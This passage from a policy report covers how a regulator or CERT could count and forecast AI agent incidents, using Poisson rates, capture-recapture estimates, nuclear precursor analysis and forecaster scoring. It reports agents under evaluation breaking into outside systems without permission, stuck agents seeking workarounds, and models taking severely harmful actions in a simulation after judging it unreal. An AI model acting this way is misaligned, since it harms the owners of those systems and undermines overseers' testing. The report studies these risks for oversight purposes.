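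Counts for recent months will also be too low because reports arrive late. In the self-driving data, the average delay was 170 days. A total for early 2026 published in July would have missed Anthropic's January break-in, which the company had not yet found. The CERT should mark recent totals as provisional and revise them.

### One rate, worked through

Anthropic has published enough to calculate a rough rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found three incidents, which is 2.1 per 100,000 runs. With so few incidents, luck has a large effect. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing exactly k incidents when the expected number is λ is then

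P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The 95% interval for λ is 0.62 to 8.77, the range of values for which three incidents would be unsurprising. Three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time if λ were 0.62, as would three or fewer if λ were 8.77. Dividing both limits by 141,006 runs gives roughly 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the incidents were not independent. All three happened in one partner's test environments, which had the same faulty internet setting. An analyst could reasonably treat that fault as a single event with three consequences. One event in 141,006 runs gives an interval of about 0.02 to 4.0 per 100,000. The top of that range is about 220 times the bottom, compared with 14 times when the three incidents are counted separately.

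The denominator is also doubtful, because only runs with the faulty setting could have produced this kind of incident. If, hypothetically, 5,000 of the runs had that setting, the rate among them would be 60 per 100,000, and the other 136,006 would provide almost no evidence of what an agent does with an open connection. Once Anthropic fixed the setting, the old average no longer described its tests.

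Anthropic's first scan also missed some transcripts, including those of the January incident. Adding that incident to the numerator without adding the missed runs to the denominator would exaggerate the rate, and Anthropic does not say how many runs it missed. Using the later scan would understate the rate, because its 481 million transcripts include many non-cyber evaluations and subagent logs, where a break-in was much less likely. Its four incidents amount to less than one per 100 million transcripts, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the first scan's. A company free to choose its own denominator could truthfully publish either figure, so a reporting scheme should define exposure before it asks for the data.

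Small numbers also make it hard to detect improvement. Suppose a developer halves its incident rate and does the same number of runs before and after the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 47 incidents before the change. At 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, that would take more than two million runs. Finding no incidents in 100,000 runs does not show that a developer's agents are safe, because a true rate of 3 per 100,000 would produce that result about one time in 20.

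### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Some incidents go unreported because nobody detects them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Organisations that agents break into may notice even less, since neither of the two that Anthropic first contacted had detected anything.

Linked case numbers let a CERT estimate how many incidents it never heard about. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wildlife. Suppose that in one year a CERT receives reports of 40 incidents from affected organisations and 30 from developers, and that 12 incidents appear in both groups. These figures are invented. Developers reported 12 of the 40 incidents that affected organisations knew about, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all incidents, their 30 reports imply a total of 100:

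estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The CERT has heard of 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 are missing. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that an incident's chance of appearing in one group does not depend on whether it appears in the other, but in practice it often does. When a developer warns an affected organisation, that organisation may file a report it would not otherwise have made. If six of the 12 matches arose this way, the affected organisations found only 34 incidents on their own, six of which developers also reported. The estimate then becomes 34 × 30 / 6 = 170. Large, noisy break-ins have a similar effect because both parties notice them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden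 Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which uses a version of the method to estimate unrecorded deaths at sea, also warns that positive dependence tends to make estimates of the hidden number too low.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Developers searching old logs may mostly find quiet intrusions that the victims missed, while victims report noisy ones carried out with downloaded models whose use no developer can see. Few reports from the two sides will then match. Analysts should leave out incidents that one side could never report. The CERT should also ask each reporter how it first learned of the event, so that analysts can remove reports that the other side prompted.

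*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method where the true answer was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, shut down the software that was relaying the logs, and then estimated how many actions had gone unlogged by comparing the logs with the system's final state, which did not depend on the relays. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and if they all count as misses, the success rate is just under 90%, so the result is good but not conclusive.

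When Theodoro compared only two sets of logs that had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. A CERT therefore needs two sources that miss incidents for different reasons. Developers and affected organisations are a better pair than two databases that both depend on newspapers.

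Accurate matching is just as important. In one of Theodoro's environments, the interval contained the true value 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when software matched them by what the action had done. In the invented example, a CERT that failed to recognise four of the 12 matches would estimate 150 incidents instead of 100, and nothing in the output would show the error. Theodoro found the same problem with uneven losses. When the logs lost a fifth more of certain hard-to-see actions, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true value only 19% of the time.

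Where the two sources clearly depend on each other, a range based on stated assumptions is less misleading than a single figure. If a CERT knows of 58 incidents and believes these are between a quarter and three quarters of all incidents, the implied total is between 77 and 232. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a more formal version of this, in which the bounds on a result widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

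### Precursors of severe incidents

Severe incidents are too rare for any of these methods, but a regulator can learn about them from precursors, lesser events that share part of the causal path to a severe one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used precursors for decades to judge how close reactors have come to core damage, the melting or breakdown of their fuel.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff read every event report that the plants must file and screen out those that clearly pose little risk. For the rest, they generally use a computer model of the particular plant, which links equipment failures and human errors to possible accidents. They enter what actually failed and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. It is classed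 as "important" if the probability is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically and its emergency generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Of the 165 event reports from that year, NRC staff analysed 24 in detail and found nine precursors. They found a tenth through an inspection, as the plant had filed no event report for it. Even a mature mandatory scheme therefore needs another source of information.

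According to Hunter's totals, the NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. A CERT that simply counted agent incidents, giving each equal weight, could easily miss a change in the few that carried most of the risk.

Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI agents, because there is no agreed causal model. A nuclear plant has a fixed set of pumps, valves and generators, and engineers agree on the outcome they want to prevent. With agents, experts would first have to choose the outcome, such as a regional power cut, and then identify the steps leading to it. Unlike a failed pump, an agent can also look for a new route when one is blocked.

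The conditional probabilities are missing as well. Suppose an agent has entered an outside company's network. With invented figures, there might be a 5% chance that the network leads to critical infrastructure, a 20% chance that nobody stops the agent in time, and a 10% chance that it then causes severe damage. Multiplying them gives one in 1,000, which would make the event significant on the NRC's scale. But if each figure could be five times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from about one in 125,000 to one in eight, a range so wide that ranking events would be pointless.

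Incident records could gradually make some of these figures more precise. For cases in which agents entered an outside system, the access field would show how many became administrators, and the oversight fields would show whether anybody could have stopped them. But the records overrepresent intrusions that went far enough to be noticed, so these shares would be too high. Correcting them requires near-miss logs from operators, which *Quantifying Automation Risk* also calls for. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for collecting reports of AI near misses.

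### Published forecasts and expert panels

Published forecasts of AI incidents still depend heavily on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to classify self-driving cars as in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, and forecast a return to a calmer phase. Phases from that database barely agreed with those from the mandatory reports, so this is closer to a forecast of news coverage than of crashes. Abraham and colleagues accept that the statistical model is inadequate alone and recommend that expert panels interpret its output. In their example, someone who knew the industry could use the press reports to identify when companies had started and stopped large deployments. This approach is plausible, but the example covered past events whose outcome was already known.

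*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models how attacks happen. It estimates the risk from cyberattacks that don't use AI, then uses human experts and language models to judge how AI changes each part of that risk. A Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities, combines these estimates into a range of possible losses. Data from CERT records could replace some of the estimates, but only records of incidents in which an adversary directed the agent would be suitable, because the model covers misuse and not agents that act without instructions.

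Expert panels usually consider much larger disasters, and their estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% likely in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites another panel with much lower estimates for an AI-related catastrophe: 0.3% by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050.

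Much of the difference comes from what counted as a catastrophe. The first group's examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the second panel's questions concerned the deaths of over 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people. A severe cyberattack could meet the first threshold through financial losses alone while causing far fewer deaths than the second requires.

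We cannot tell from incident data which panel is right, because a CERT might record hundreds of break-ins without learning how many would have led to a disaster on either scale. The second panel also answered questions about a smaller AI harm event and about losses from cybercrime. Answers like those can be checked sooner, and checking them would help identify which forecasters deserve more trust on questions about larger disasters.

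*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, so a CERT could obtain dozens of forecasts each quarter without paying a panel. The paper lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge, and many of a regulator's questions are conditional, such as how many incidents there would be if developers had to block internet access during tests.

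### Questions that the records could settle

A good forecasting question is worded so that two people checking the records would reach the same answer. For example, a question might ask, "Will the CERT record at least ten incidents in the first quarter of 2027 in which an agent under evaluation reached a real system without its owner's permission?" The question should state that one case number counts as one incident, however many agents took part. It should also set a date for checking the answer, perhaps 90 days after the quarter ends, because most entries for the July intrusion changed after the first report.

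Forecasters can then receive a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the CERT recorded ten such incidents and 0.49 if it did not, while always answering 50% gives 0.25. Forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting the same number as in the last quarter, because anyone can score well on an easy question.

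Each field in the record would support different forecasts. The third column of the table gives the main reason for caution.

| Field | Forecast it makes possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and developer | Share of incidents that come from developers' own agents | Unknown operators, especially with downloaded models |
| Permission and adversary's direction | Number of uninstructed break-ins, separate from crimes | Many answers may stay "undetermined" |
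| Stage of the run | Incident rate in evaluation, internal use and deployment | Needs exposure for each stage |
| Outside access and safeguards | Whether incidents fall after operators close a type of gap | Operators may make several changes at once |
| Model and version | Whether a new version has a lower rate than the last | Few incidents per version |
| Human oversight | Share of incidents in which nobody was checking the agent | Depends on detailed logs |
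| Harm and highest access | Share of intrusions that reach administrator level | Minor intrusions go unreported |
| Matching report | Number of incidents that nobody reported | The two sources influence each other |

Even with exposure data, comparing incident rates between categories can mislead. Suppose evaluation runs with reduced safeguards have twice the incident rate of other evaluation runs. Those runs may also involve harder tasks, and agents that get stuck seem more likely to look for a workaround. *Quantifying Automation Risk* gives a formula for how strong a hidden factor like task difficulty must be to explain the whole difference. For a doubled rate, hard tasks would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in the runs with reduced safeguards and make an incident at least 3.4 times as likely. Both are possible when developers reserve their hardest hacking tests for models without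 safeguards, so the operator's description of the task matters here too.

### What limits the forecasts

Models change faster than incidents accumulate, so a rate based on last year's agents may be badly out of date. In a simulation based on one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Calculating a separate rate for each version avoids mixing old and new models but leaves very few cases per rate. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved three different models, so each model's rate would be based on a single incident.

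The newer models' 30% may be a poor guide to real behaviour. They took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave better with real systems, or they might wrongly decide that a real system is simulated, as earlier models did. A CERT should therefore compare test results with deployment incidents for several models before using tests to forecast incidents.

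Scoring also works poorly for the rarest events. Suppose the true chance of a severe incident in a given year is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.00008, so even decades of results would probably not be enough to tell which of them was right. Other scoring rules penalise the second forecaster more heavily, but only once the event occurs. For severe incidents, regulators will have to rely on judgement about causes, informed by forecasters who have done well on questions that could be checked against the records.
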